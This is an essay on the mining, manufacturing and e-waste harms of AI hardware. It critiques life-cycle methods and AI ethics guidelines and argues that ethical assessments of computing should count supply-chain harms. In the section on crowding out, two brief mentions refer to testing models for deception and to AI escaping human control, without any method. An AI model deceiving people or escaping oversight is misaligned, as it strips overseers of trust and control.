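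Predicting the effect of a boycott or a surge in AI spending requires the consequential answer, which depends on which mines respond to the price. For tantalum, the hand-dug mines probably respond first, because diggers can start or stop within weeks. But part of Australia's tantalum is a by-product of lithium mining, so its output depends mainly on the lithium price.

The same problem arises when one mine produces two metals. Suppose a Congolese mine yields ten tonnes of copper for each tonne of cobalt. Cobalt then accounts for 9 percent of the mine's harm by mass, or 23 percent by value if it sells for three times the price of copper. If we count only the harm added by demand for cobalt, its share may be almost zero, because the company would dig for the copper anyway. Under ISO 14044, analysts should avoid dividing harm this way where they can, for example by studying each process separately.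 Where they can't, they should preferably use a physical relationship such as mass, with value as a fallback. Following this order keeps studies consistent, but it doesn't make mass the right basis for dividing responsibility for an injury.

### Why labour abuse and conflict drop out

None of the 16 impact categories in *More than Carbon* covers injuries at work, forced labour or payments to armed groups. Life-cycle assessment needs a fixed factor that converts a quantity of material into damage. A kilogram of nitrogen trifluoride warms the planet equally wherever it escapes, but no fixed factor converts a kilogram of coltan into these other harms. A kilogram dug at Rubaya in March 2024 would have the same environmental score as one dug there in May, although the armed group M23 took the mines in between.

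Life-cycle assessment databases add to the problem because they mostly describe average production. A brand that switched from an abusive mine to a decent one could see no change in its assessment.

Some of these harms can be quantified. A gram of tantalum takes about four grams of coltan. M23 earned roughly $7 per kilogram of coltan at Rubaya, so a card with one gram of tantalum from there would have brought the group about three cents. But no factor converts that payment into an amount of violence.

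Social life cycle assessment is an attempt to fill the gap. The UN Environment Programme published guidelines for it in 2009 and revised them in 2020. Analysts keep the structure of an ordinary LCA but examine effects on workers, local communities and other groups. Most start from a database such as PSILCA, which estimates how many hours of work each industry in each country puts into a product. It then weights the hours by risk:

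S = Σₖ hₖwₖ

Here hₖ is the number of hours in industry k, and wₖ is the weight for a danger such as forced labour or fatal accidents. The weight is 1 for a medium risk, 10 for a high risk and 100 for a very high one, so an hour in a very high-risk industry counts as much as 100 hours in a medium-risk one. The database's developers chose that ratio without basing it on any measurement.

Ekener-Petersen and Finnveden (2013) used country-level data in this way to study a generic laptop, and found that workers and local communities faced the greatest risks. Such results help a company decide where to look first, but they can't show whether anyone was hurt, because the scores measure risk across whole countries or industries. Rubaya and a well-run mine elsewhere in Congo would get the same score. Smuggled coltan would get a better one, because it has Rwandan papers and an analyst would look up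 the risks of mining in Rwanda.

Analysts can replace these averages with records from particular sites, as the UN guidelines encourage. For a factory, that may mean interviewing workers in private, as Verité did in Malaysia. For coltan, they would need the mine logbooks and transaction data that ITSCI has declined to release.

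## Have computing ethics and AI ethics left hardware out?

The first AI ethics guidelines mostly left out mining, factory work and e-waste. Later writers have discussed the electricity that AI uses and sometimes the emissions from making chips, but they still seldom mention miners or factory workers. Scholars of media, business and engineering studied these harms long before the guidelines appeared, so AI ethics has neglected them more than computing research as a whole has.

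### What the guidelines mention

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles from companies, governments and other bodies. Transparency appeared in 73 of them and sustainability in 14. Some of those 14 called for AI that helps restore ecosystems or promotes peace, and one asked companies to take responsibility for job losses, so the count overstates the attention to AI's own footprint. Jobin and colleagues cite only one document for the aim of making AI more energy-efficient and reducing its ecological footprint. Principles about work mostly concerned people whose jobs AI might replace.

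Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, looked for hardware more directly. He recorded which issues each of 21 prominent guidelines discussed in at least a paragraph. Fifteen covered the common good, sustainability or well-being, but only one covered AI's "hidden costs", meaning energy, resources and low-paid online work such as labelling data. That one was a 2018 report from the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre that the scholar Kate Crawford co-founded. Hagendorff named lithium mining, rare earths and e-waste among the missing subjects. A few other guidelines may have mentioned these subjects briefly, since his method excluded most passing mentions.

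The newest count, *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), covers government policy. It assessed 135 countries up to September 2025 and found that 36, or 27 percent, had a framework on AI's environmental effects, while 58 percent had one on transparency. Only six of the environmental frameworks had legal force. The difference between Jobin's 17 percent and this 27 percent doesn't show a rise, because Jobin's team counted documents and the index counted countries.

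Adams and colleagues also found labour protections in 39 countries, but these concern people whose work AI changes, monitors or replaces. They argue that governance should cover minerals and hardware supply chains, yet their index has no separate indicator for either. One of their examples of good practice, a rule in Viet Nam, covers only the electricity used to run data centres, requiring new ones to draw less than 1.4 units for every unit that reaches the computers.

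Some documents go further. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) attributes environmental damage and injustice in mining communities to specialised hardware. *From Principles to Practice* (2024), a review of AI ethics and regulation, includes e-waste and the recycling of AI hardware under sustainability, though its summary of the principle doesn't mention mines.

### UNESCO and the EU

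In its 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, the most widely endorsed text on AI ethics, UNESCO asks governments and companies to assess AI's environmental impact over its whole life cycle, including the impact of "raw material extraction for supporting the manufacturing of AI technologies". According to *Framework, Standards, Applications and Best practices of Responsible AI* (2025), 193 member states have adopted the Recommendation.

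That sentence shows that AI ethics has not ignored hardware completely. It may have had some influence, since a Panamanian bill that Adams and colleagues describe closely follows UNESCO's wording on the unsustainable exploitation of natural resources. But UNESCO treats mining as an environmental matter, and its chapter on labour is mainly about skills and changing jobs, so neither covers a miner buried by a collapsed hillside. The Recommendation is not binding.

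The EU's early guidelines were similarly broad. In 2019 its High-Level Expert Group on AI asked developers to assess a system's "entire supply chain" for environmental harm, and gave the energy used in training as an example. *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a review of such initiatives, credited the group with acknowledging the environmental side of creating AI.

The EU's lawmakers then took a narrower approach. In *AI Software/Hardware as Mind/Body Problem*, completed in 2022, Čufar (2024) objected that the draft AI Act ignored the people and environments harmed before a product reaches Europe. The final Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' known or estimated energy consumption and encourages voluntary codes on environmental sustainability. It imposes no duties concerning mines, chip factories or e-waste. Her objection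 therefore still applies to the Act, but less to EU law as a whole, which regulates conflict minerals, batteries and electronic waste separately.

### What AI developers disclose

AI developers have disclosed embodied impact only irregularly, and OpenAI published no hardware details for GPT-4. Meta's paper on Llama 2 (2023) put the emissions from training at 539 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The paper noted that making the hardware would add to this but didn't estimate by how much. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025), which describes the model's testing, mentions a yearly analysis of the company's carbon footprint but gives no figure.

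Other developers have published more about the emissions from making hardware. The BigScience project estimated in 2022 that making the equipment accounted for about 11 of the 50 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent emitted in training its BLOOM language model. Google estimated in 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant emits 0.03 grams, including a share for making the hardware.

In 2025 the French developer Mistral published a life cycle assessment of its Large 2 model, estimating 20,400 tonnes of emissions from training and 18 months of use. Electricity and other operating impacts accounted for 85.5 percent of the emissions but only 29 percent of the minerals and metals used up. A company that reports only the carbon from its electricity therefore leaves out most of the mineral and metal depletion. None of these developers reported injuries, forced labour or payments to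 armed groups, which a life cycle assessment wouldn't include.

### How hardware entered the debate

Crawford and Vladan Joler, a Serbian designer and academic, did more than anyone to bring hardware into AI ethics. In *Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), an essay with a large diagram, they traced an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, from the mining of its metals to its disposal. They argued that even a trivial voice command depends on a planetary system for extracting minerals, labour and data. The diagram is good evidence of what the system includes, but it doesn't measure the harm one Echo causes. An ordinary speaker with no AI would share much of the Echo's hardware chain.

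In *Atlas of AI* (2021), Crawford extended the argument from one device to the whole industry. She described a lithium mine in Nevada, tin mining in Indonesia and the waste lake near Baotou, and concluded that AI is an extractive industry, "neither artificial nor intelligent". The book is persuasive that AI depends on mines but less convincing about how much of the mining is for AI, since most lithium goes into batteries and AI accelerators need little of it.

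Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, gave the subject a place within AI ethics with a 2021 article on sustainable AI. She distinguished using AI for sustainability from making AI itself sustainable, and called for attention to the latter throughout a product's life to promote ecological integrity and social justice. Her definition is broad enough to include hardware, but she said little about it. The life cycle she listed ran from generating the idea through training to governance, with no separate stage for mining or chip-making, and her main example was carbon from training.

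Valdivia proposed widening the idea of algorithmic harm, which scholars had mostly used for the effects of software, to cover damage along the supply chain. Her fieldwork in Querétaro shows how hard it can be to link such damage to AI. Juan, from the Indigenous community of Maconí, told her that people there walked four hours a day to fetch water. Valdivia writes that the data centres, about 150 kilometres away, could draw on Maconí's water in the future. Juan blamed the existing shortage on drought and a mine, which she doesn't connect to AI. The case is better evidence that industries compete for scarce water than that AI caused Maconí's shortage.

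#### Lehuedé's "elemental ethics"

In *An elemental ethics for artificial intelligence*, Lehuedé (2024) studied activists rather than products. One group, MOSACAT, opposed a Google data centre in Santiago, and the other, a council of 18 Lickan Antay communities, resists lithium extraction in Chile's Atacama Desert. He interviewed six people, ran a workshop with MOSACAT and joined a protest.

He argues that both groups defended water as a resource and as part of their daily life and way of being. He calls this view "elemental ethics". On this view, water, air and land should not be treated as mere infrastructure for AI, and companies should recognise obligations to places and the people who live there. A life cycle assessment could count water lost in the Atacama as equal to water saved in another equally dry place, but someone who holds an elemental ethics would reject that exchange.

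Lehuedé offers this as a complement to quantitative methods. He acknowledges that AI was not central to either group's activism and that electric vehicles drive most of the demand for lithium, so the "ethics for AI" is his interpretation of what the groups said about water. It shows what a carbon figure leaves out, but not how to decide when two communities' needs conflict.

These writers have not yet changed the field as a whole. Luccioni, Pistilli and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Gap* that AI researchers still often treat ethical and environmental questions separately. They give the example of carbon studies that ignore how the pursuit of ever larger models also prices out most researchers.

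### What the 2026 workshop can show

Arnez-Jordan and colleagues make the strongest recent claim that hardware has been neglected. They argue that AI ethics must extend to hardware, and that studies conducted with affected groups on the ethics and governance of chip-making are largely absent from major conferences such as FAccT, the main one on fairness in computing. They do not count conference papers to support the second claim. Their own evidence comes from a two-day workshop in Europe in early 2025.

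The workshop brought together 18 experts, nine from industry, five from universities and four from policy. Most were based in Germany or elsewhere in Europe, and few were women. Sony and the German chip-maker Infineon helped to organise the workshop. Thirteen people joined the group exercises on the first day and 11 on the second.

The researchers sorted the participants' worksheets into nine groups of challenges:

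- environmental damage
- moving factories between countries
- transparency
- industrial espionage
- education
- competition
- governance
- human rights
- outside influences

They then drew out three tensions, which are their own synthesis and which the participants did not vote on. Governments that want their own chip factories duplicate plants, which multiplies the use of water and chemicals. Secrecy about suppliers hides harm to workers and the environment. The cost of factories, together with export controls, excludes poorer countries from shaping AI.

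A workshop like this can show which problems informed people connect with one another and suggest questions for research. A study of one plant, for example, would miss the duplication of factories. But a discussion among 18 people can't establish how common a harm is, or whether national chip programmes have increased pollution. The list also reflects who attended. Industrial espionage is a separate challenge on it, but no miners or production workers took part. The researchers recommend repeating the exercise with workers and communities near mines and factories. Even their main proposal, a traffic-light label for devices, would show emissions but not labour conditions.

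### Older work outside AI ethics

Other fields had studied many of these harms before AI ethics guidelines existed. In engineering, *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (Williams, Ayres and Heller, 2002) calculated that a two-gram memory chip took about 1.6 kilograms of fossil fuel, 72 grams of chemicals and 32 kilograms of water to make and use. *Challenging the Chip* (2006), a collection edited by Smith, Sonnenfeld and Pellow, brought together research on sick workers, polluted groundwater and e-waste in several countries.

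Media scholars came to hardware by asking what digital culture is made of. Jennifer Gabrys studied how electronics become waste in *Digital Rubbish* (2011), and Jussi Parikka wrote about the minerals used to make them in *A Geology of Media* (2015). Lehuedé and Valdivia both cite this tradition. Valdivia also acknowledges a large literature on the environmental conflicts around digital infrastructure, but complains that researchers had studied the parts separately and critics of AI had rarely used the results.

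Business scholars studied the same supply chains as a problem of corporate responsibility. Kim and Davis (2016) analysed the first conflict minerals reports of more than 1,000 companies and found that about 80 percent couldn't determine where their minerals came from. NVIDIA reports much the same difficulty today. The study appeared in a leading management journal before most AI ethics guidelines existed.

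Computing ethics had at least acknowledged environmental harm. In its 1992 code of ethics, the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computer scientists, told its members to watch for damage to the "local or global environment". The code didn't mention mines or factories, and it addressed system designers, who usually had little to do with making the machines. AI ethics had both this general principle and a detailed literature available, but seldom connected them.

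This history weakens the claim that nobody was paying attention, but the gap can still cause harm. A company that follows an AI ethics guideline will look for the harms listed there. If smelters appear only in a management journal, the people who review its AI products may never consider them.

### Why the gap arose

Hagendorff attributes the neglect of hardware to a preference for problems that AI researchers can solve. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in about 80 percent of the guidelines he reviewed, and researchers had already built technical tools for all three. Čufar traces the neglect further back, to a long Western habit of ranking mind above body, which leads people to treat software as the real AI and overlook the machines. Her idea is hard to test, and taken alone it would predict neglect of electricity too. But electricity became a major topic after Strubell,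 Ganesh and McCallum's 2019 estimate of the emissions from training language models.

Researchers can measure electricity use on their own computers, but to estimate the harm from making a GPU, they need data from its suppliers or, as Falk's team did, have to take one apart. This fits the order in which these subjects entered the debate: electricity first, embodied carbon later and labour conditions hardly at all.

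Distance from the mines probably made the harms easy to overlook. The United States and Britain produced 34 of the 84 documents in Jobin's collection, and no African or South American country produced one of its own. Čufar argues that keeping mines out of sight also helps to sell technology as clean. But business scholars and campaigners in rich countries were just as far from the mines and still knew about the harms. American activists were ranking electronics companies on conflict minerals by 2010.

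Secrecy explains the lack of data on hardware's harms better than it explains why ethics guidelines omit the subject. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues cite research showing that leading firms use trade secrets and non-disclosure agreements to keep their suppliers silent. Companies that publish carbon figures largely choose what to include. These practices make a life cycle assessment difficult, but they wouldn't prevent a guideline from discussing mining. Companies had been filing conflict minerals reports since 2014, before most of the guidelines appeared.

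The remaining explanation is that people who work on AI ethics have no say over what their employers buy. Hagendorff writes that companies neither train engineers in ethics nor give them the power to raise concerns. Interviews reported in King's College London's *AI engineers don't feel empowered to tackle sustainability crisis, new research suggests* partly support him. Most participants felt they had limited responsibility for environmental harm and blamed the large companies that provide language models. One described sustainability as "not a metric of performance". But the interviews were about carbon emissions, not hardware purchases, and the participants were AI practitioners, not members of ethics teams. A lack of power inside companies also can't explain most of the omissions, because individual companies wrote only 19 of Jobin's 84 documents. Government agencies wrote 18, and governments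 buy a great deal of computing equipment.

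## Why should an ethical assessment of computing count these harms?

An ethical assessment of computing should count the harms of making and scrapping hardware because, like the harms of using it, they are foreseeable results of having the technology. Critics reply that these harms are common to all electronics, that other laws deal with them, that AI's share is small, that they distract from worse problems, and that the benefits make up for them. Each reply is partly right about how much the harms matter or who should deal with them, but none is a good reason to leave them out, and an assessment can count them without condemning the technology.

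### The argument in four steps

An ethical assessment is a judgment about whether and how people should make, buy or use a technology. A company's review board may write one, and so may a government, a university or a philosopher. Writers who want these assessments to cover hardware rarely set out their reasoning in order, but most of them rely on something like this:

1. Making and discarding computing hardware, as companies now do it, causes serious harm.
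2. People who build computing systems create demand that helps to sustain this harm.
3. To assess a technology ethically is to weigh the foreseeable harms of producing and discarding it as well as those of using it.
4. Distance, separate ownership and the sharing of materials with other products do not justify leaving these harms out.

So an ethical assessment of computing should count these harms. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must reject at least one of the four steps. The conclusion does not settle how much weight the harms deserve or who is to blame for them.

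### What if every mine were safe?

The argument starts from harm that is happening now, and some serious cases are enough to support it. Several are hard to dispute, such as the landslides at Rubaya, the dam failure at Chambishi and the debt bondage that Verité found in Malaysia.

Supporters sometimes overstate the harm. Thomas, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The case for a broader approach to AI assurance*, a paper on how organisations check that their AI is ethical, write that over 40,000 of Congo's cobalt miners are children. This is a common misreading of UNICEF's 2014 estimate. The household survey's lower figure of several thousand is enough to support the case for counting these harms.

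If every mine were safe, no armed group taxed the ore, fabs kept their solvents away from workers and rivers, and recyclers no longer burned cables, most of the harm would be gone and assessors would have little left to count. The count should fall as the harm does, because a company that cleans up its suppliers ought to get credit for it.

A copper mine where nobody gets hurt still does some damage. It has to store its tailings somewhere, and it may take land from people who never wanted to sell. How much harm is left to count depends partly on whether digging up a landscape is a harm in itself.

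### Does a small share still count?

Money connects the makers of computing systems to these harms. Attard-Frost and Widder (2023), in *The Ethics of AI Value Chains*, prefer "value chain" to "supply chain" because goods move towards the user while money, information and knowledge also flow back. An AI company that pays for servers also pays, through several intermediaries, for solder, capacitors and wafer cleaning. It is harder to say whether one purchase changes anything at a mine, but that question is about a single buyer's responsibility. An assessment of a technology should consider the demand from everyone who builds it.

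Critics can accept all this and still object that AI's demand for metals is tiny. A year's NVIDIA AI cards contain about 0.02 percent of the copper mined worldwide. Growth in data centres of all kinds would add only about 2 percent to copper demand by 2030 and 3 percent to demand for rare earths, according to International Energy Agency estimates reported by Fides, a Catholic news agency. On these figures, copper mines would change little if AI disappeared.

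A buyer's share of a market is a poor measure of the harm connected to that buyer. Suppose one product uses half the supply of a mineral whose mining injures six people a year, and another uses 0.1 percent of the supply of a mineral whose mining injures 10,000. If we assign injuries in proportion to the mass used, the first product accounts for three a year and the second for ten.

If every industry ignored harms to which it contributed only a small share, some harms would be left out of every assessment. For example, if a thousand industries each bought 0.1 percent of a metal's supply and ignored any share below 1 percent, all thousand assessments would show no harm from mining it, however many miners died.

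Critics are right, though, that a small share should usually carry little weight. AI cards contain almost no cobalt, so a report on a language model that opened with child cobalt miners would mislead its readers. Assessors also have limited time and may reasonably drop an item once a rough estimate shows that it is trivial. But dropping an item without an estimate is a mistake, because the share varies so much by stage of production. The same companies that buy a tiny share of the world's copper take about 90 percent of its advanced chip packaging. Fides also reports estimates that gallium demand could rise by as much as 11 percent.

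### Should production count at all?

Researchers already count production harms when they compare other technologies. In a 2007 comparison of ways to generate electricity, published in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson counted deaths among workers as well as deaths from air pollution. An assessment of nuclear power that left out uranium mining and radioactive waste would seem incomplete, even if the reactors ran perfectly.

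AI ethicists already count harms from making software. They object to companies training models on novels without the writers' permission, to low pay for data labellers, and to the emissions from training. Someone who counts these harms can't exclude mining just because it happens before anybody uses the product.

#### "These harms aren't special to AI"

Thomas and colleagues argue that AI's harms should be seen as part of the wider problem. They consider the objection that supply chain checks are important but may belong in a separate discussion, because the same harms occur when companies make laptops or run search engines. They call such objections to their proposal "not incorrect but misguided".

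Čufar agrees that AI doesn't differ in essence from clothing, furniture or toys in how it is produced, transported and thrown away. She thinks people overlook the harms AI shares with other goods because they are so keen to discuss what makes it new.

Discrimination isn't unique to AI either. Banks refused loans to people because of their race long before lending algorithms existed, and AI ethicists still count it as a harm when an algorithm does it. If AI ethics counted only harms unique to AI, it would lose most of its subject.

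When two options cause the same harm, that harm doesn't affect the choice between them. If a firm is choosing between two ways of doing a job, and both need the same laptops, it can ignore the harm done in making the laptops. If one option also needs a rack of accelerators, the firm should count the harm done in making the rack.

A comparison between two AI models tests the objection more directly. Two companies could train equally capable models, each using 57 million card hours, the unofficial figure for GPT-4. If one company runs its A100 cards for three years and the other scraps them after 18 months, the first model uses up about 2,170 cards and the second about 4,340. The second model therefore takes another three tonnes of copper and causes more chip-making and e-waste.

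Suppose two companies build models that are equally accurate, fair and private, and that users can't tell apart, but the first company does less damage in building its model. An assessor who looked only at the models' use would have to rank them equally. Yet the smaller amount of damage seems a good reason to prefer the first company's model, even though other products, such as toasters, cause the same kind of damage.

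The example depends on everything else being equal, which is rarely true in practice. The second company might sell its old cards to someone who keeps using them, and newer cards might save enough electricity to make up for some of the damage. Three tonnes of copper matters little compared with what a widely used model may do to its users' jobs or privacy. Production harms will often decide a close choice between two systems, but less often whether to build one at all.

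Critics have a stronger case when they discuss remedies. A rule that covered only tantalum bought for AI chips would miss most of the trade, and smugglers could sell to other buyers. Thomas and colleagues agree that checks on AI's supply chain should draw on those that other industries already use.

#### "They belong to trade and labour law"

Another objection is that other people are already responsible for these harms, since labour inspectors know about factories while AI ethicists know about models. The economist Jagdish Bhagwati argued similarly in the 1990s against putting labour standards into trade treaties. He thought each goal needed its own institution, and that workers' rights belonged with the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency.

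This is a sensible way to divide enforcement, because AI ethicists have little training in mine safety, which shows in their mistakes about cobalt. But an assessor can count these harms without enforcing anything. A review board can take the findings of someone else's supplier audit into account, just as it can rely on an engineer's report without checking the calculations.

The objection also assumes that other institutions are dealing with these harms. The International Labour Organization can investigate governments and publish what it finds, but it can't fine anyone. Congo's mining inspectors can't enter pits that M23 controls. Assessors can reasonably spend less time on a harm that has a competent regulator, but they have more reason to raise it when there isn't one.

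Attard-Frost and Widder criticise the EU's AI Act and a Canadian bill, which later lapsed, for setting no requirements on hardware. They think lawmakers had an incomplete understanding of what goes into AI. But the EU's omission may not be a fault, because lawmakers can divide a subject among several statutes, and the EU covers hardware in others. Someone deciding whether a system is worth building still has to consider the hardware and the rest of the system together.

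### Distance, ownership and the hospital scanner

The fourth step rules out three excuses for ignoring a harm that would otherwise count. One is that the harm happens far away. Few people think it is more acceptable to poison a river because it runs through another country. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that it also makes no moral difference whether a child you could help lives next door or ten thousand miles away. Many philosophers disagree, since people seem to owe more help to those close to them, but the argument here is only about harm.

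Distance makes evidence harder to get. For example, nobody knows how much of the arsenic in Thailand's Kok River came from rare earth mines. An assessor should give an uncertain harm less weight than a certain one, but the discount is for uncertainty, not distance, and should shrink as the evidence improves.

NVIDIA owns no mines and has no direct relationship with any smelter. This is a stronger defence against blame than against counting the harms, because an assessment can count a harm without blaming the maker. A planner assessing a new motorway counts the crashes she expects on it, even though other people will be driving, some of them drunk.

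The remaining excuse for not counting these harms is that other products share the materials. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues note that chips go into cars, phones and medical devices as well as AI. Suppose a smelter sells tantalum from one batch to two capacitor makers, one supplying a company that builds AI servers and the other a company that builds hospital scanners. The argument is that if the tantalum counts against the server, it must also count against the scanner, and objecting to scanners would be absurd.

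Counting these harms doesn't require anyone to object to medical scanners, which would be absurd. A gram of tantalum counts equally against a scanner and any other machine, because the miner's injury is the same whichever one the metal goes into. But the scanner also finds tumours, which is a very good reason to build it. An assessor can record the harm, approve the purchase and ask the manufacturer to find a cleaner supplier.

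A hospital may use an AI server to read its scans in the morning, and an advertising firm may rent the same server in the afternoon. Making the server has already caused harm, but its benefits depend on how people use it. An assessor therefore can't decide whether the harm was worthwhile by looking at the hardware alone.

### Does hardware crowd out the harms only AI causes?

People who study AI have limited time, and few others can test a model for deception or find out why it rejects certain loan applicants. Labour-rights groups can investigate a smelter. If AI ethicists spend their time on mines, they may neglect problems that nobody else will handle.

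There is little sign that hardware is taking over AI ethics, since it gets little attention even in research on AI's environmental impact. Kudina, van Uffelen and colleagues (2026), in *The ethics in sustainable AI*, reviewed 92 academic papers on that impact and found that only 22 mentioned materials or e-waste. Čufar, who wants hardware to get more attention, says that hardware issues are not more important than software ones.

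Some supporters of counting hardware make the opposite complaint. Lehuedé argues that AI safety researchers, who study how powerful AI might escape human control, have ignored structural inequality and the supply chain. Attard-Frost (2023), in a summary of the paper with Widder, goes further, concluding that speculative issues such as "superintelligence", AI far more capable than people, do not warrant significant study by evidence-based researchers.

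It is a mistake to ignore the risk of an AI catastrophe because it hasn't happened, and a more serious one now than in 2023, because AI systems have become much more capable. Engineers are right to study the risk that an intact tailings dam will burst. It is also wrong to ignore miners' injuries because they are less dramatic than a future catastrophe.

The objection is stronger against campaigning on these harms than against counting them. A research group that spends a year investigating tantalum smugglers gives up a year of other work, and a specialist such as Global Witness would probably do it better. Counting takes much less time. A company that already collects supplier audits needs only an afternoon to give them to the people who review its models. An AI ethicist with only an hour for hardware should probably spend it reading other people's findings.

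### Can the benefits make up for the harm?

AI and computers do a great deal of good, and one objection is that this good may far outweigh the harm of making them. Unlike the others, this objection concedes that the harm counts. Nobody can show that benefits outweigh a harm without first estimating the harm, so a critic who says that AI is worth the harm needs the same figures as someone who disagrees.

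Many researchers think in terms of such trade-offs. Kudina and colleagues found that 24 of their 92 papers set the environmental harm of AI against a benefit such as accuracy, privacy or health. They describe one paper that raises the question of how to weigh cures that AI may help find against illness caused by climate change, to which data centres contribute.

Adding up costs and benefits is more difficult when they go to different people. Kudina and colleagues report one paper's criticism of this method, that a gain for society may not reach every individual. Under economists' Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers in full. The winners don't have to pay, so a change can pass the test even if ChatGPT's users could compensate a trapped miner at Rubaya but give him nothing.

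The size of each person's gain may matter too. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined Jones, a worker pinned down by equipment in a television station and receiving painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to interrupt a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thought it should do so however many people were watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones was suffering.

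If Scanlon is right, a billion slightly faster emails can't justify crushing one miner. But some of AI's benefits matter as much to the people who receive them as the harms do to the miners. A model that helps doctors catch cancers they would have missed could save patients' lives. So Scanlon's reasoning weakens appeals to convenience much more than appeals to medicine. A utilitarian, who adds up gains and losses across everyone, would reject that reasoning and might accept the harm to the miner if enough emails were sped up.

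Medical benefits don't justify every harm either. In one paper in the review, Cristina Richie criticises the assumption that every available health technology is medically necessary and that its emissions therefore don't matter. A hospital might, for example, buy an AI system that doesn't improve any patient's treatment.

Computing could also deliver most of its benefits without most of these harms. Making chips doesn't require workers to be in debt to recruiters. M23's tax on the gram of tantalum that might go into an AI card is about three cents, and the card sells for tens of thousands of dollars. Decent practice would cost more than three cents, since the war in North Kivu is a far bigger obstacle than the price of ore. But the benefits of the finished product don't excuse failing to make cheap improvements where they are available. Arnez-Jordan and colleagues accept that their proposals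 for the chip industry also have drawbacks, and recommend that future research weigh them.

Pope Leo XIV takes a stricter view. *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* (McKeown, 2026) reports the Pope's position that efficiency gains are nothing to celebrate if they are built on exploitation. His encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), a letter to the Catholic Church on AI and human dignity, rejects the idea that an economy can create wealth first and deal with justice afterwards. It argues that justice concerns every phase, "from resource acquisition to financing, and from production to consumption". On this view, a company can't make up for exploiting its suppliers' workers with a generous donation.

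The reasoning doesn't depend on religious authority, which won't persuade everyone. Factory managers who hold a migrant's passport wrong him at that moment. Later payments may compensate him, but they don't make the coercion acceptable.

### Three other ways to reach the conclusion

The four-step argument relies on the causal link between hardware purchases and the harm they sustain. Three other arguments lead to the same conclusion but rely less on that link.

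#### Consistency

Companies and governments have already committed to principles such as transparency, fairness and avoiding harm. Thomas and colleagues work within these principles and argue that organisations apply them too narrowly. They found that 261 tools in a database of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, list transparency among their aims, but they write that transparency about where hardware comes from is largely ignored. Current checks could therefore certify a system as "ethical" even if its makers know nothing about the mines that supplied materials for its hardware.

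This argument is useful inside organisations because it doesn't require a company to accept a new moral theory. An employee can point to the principle on the company's website and ask why the company applies it only to software.

Some principles extend to hardware better than others. "Avoid harm" applies to a miner as easily as to a user, but "fairness" in AI ethics often has a technical meaning, such as equal error rates for men and women, that does not apply to a tin mine. A company could also escape the charge of inconsistency by rewriting its principle to cover only users, but it would then have to defend that choice in public.

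#### Justice

*Magnifica Humanitas* also points out that most people can't easily get the benefits of scientific and technological progress. When these people also suffer the harms, the complaint is about justice. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) summarises a similar argument by the political scientist Peter Dauvergne. He observed that the people who benefit from manufacturing live in different places from the people it harms, and cited AI hardware's use of tantalum from places where human rights are poorly protected.

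Justice also concerns how harms and benefits are distributed. Imagine two systems that each cause ten injuries. In one, the injured people are users who knew the danger and benefited from the system. In the other, they are miners who never see the product. The second system looks worse, even though the number of injuries is the same. Justice supports remedies such as compensation, safer work or a say in whether the mine opens, even when the technology does more good than harm overall.

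The division between those who gain and those who lose is less clear than Dauvergne's observation suggests. The Samsung workers who developed leukaemia lived in a rich country that exports chips, and miners support their families with their wages. Few of the papers that Kudina and colleagues reviewed would help to clarify this division. Eleven emphasised justice, equity or fairness, but only three of them dealt with how benefits and burdens should be shared, and few drew on any theory of justice.

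#### What AI is

The remaining argument is that extraction is part of AI itself, not just a consequence of it. Čufar treats AI as "hardware/software", two parts that neither engineers nor ethicists can really separate. National Catholic Reporter quotes Leo making a similar point: "Nothing in the world of AI is immaterial or magical." Attard-Frost and Widder argue that researchers who follow only the flow of data will miss the minerals in the machine and the fuel used to transport it.

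Counting these harms corrects the misleading picture of AI as pure software, which makes mining look like someone else's responsibility. An assessor who thinks of AI as machines running programs will ask where the machines came from without being prompted.

Drawing a moral conclusion from a definition is much harder. Piano makers once covered their keys with ivory, and in East Africa traders used enslaved porters to carry the tusks to the coast. That was a good reason to object to the pianos of the time. Later makers switched to plastic and their instruments were still pianos, so the cruelty had been part of the supply chain but didn't define a piano.

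AI is probably similar. It needs mined metals, but it doesn't need child miners or armed groups. So AI is physical, but calling it exploitative by nature goes too far. Čufar's position seems closer to the claim that AI is physical. She writes that AI produced by dispossession can't be fair, and that a sustainable industry would sell fewer, longer-lasting and more expensive products, though such an industry would still need mining.

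If every mine were safe, anyone who relies on the four steps would have little left to object to. The Chilean activists whom Lehuedé studied might still object, because they value water and land as part of their way of life. On their view, even careful extraction needs a justification, and the people who live there should have a say in whether that justification is good enough. Readers who share that view will count harms other than injuries and pollution too, and the four-step argument can't show whether they are right.

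### From counting to condemning

Some writers go on to reject the technology, or at least its present direction. *The Problem of Sustainable AI* argues that enthusiasm for greener AI gives an illusion of progress within an exploitative system, and concludes that a climate-friendly future requires a different path. Kudina and colleagues quote two philosophers, Scott Robbins and Aimee van Wynsberghe, who want developers to ask before creating any model whether it is worth the environmental harm, and who expect the answer "will often be no".

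Only three of the 92 papers in the review treat not building a system as a possible solution, while 82 are optimistic that AI can become more sustainable or fairer. Their authors may be too optimistic because they are often proposing a technical fix themselves. But a list of harms is not enough to justify pessimism.

To condemn a whole technology, a critic has to show that its harms outweigh its benefits, or that they include wrongs no benefit can justify. She must also show that nobody could realistically make it in a better way. A critic who objects on behalf of the people harmed should ask whether giving up the technology would help them. A farmer whose well a chip factory has polluted would probably gain if the factory closed, but a digger at Rubaya might lose the only paid work within reach, as the survivors who went back to the pits seem to have judged.

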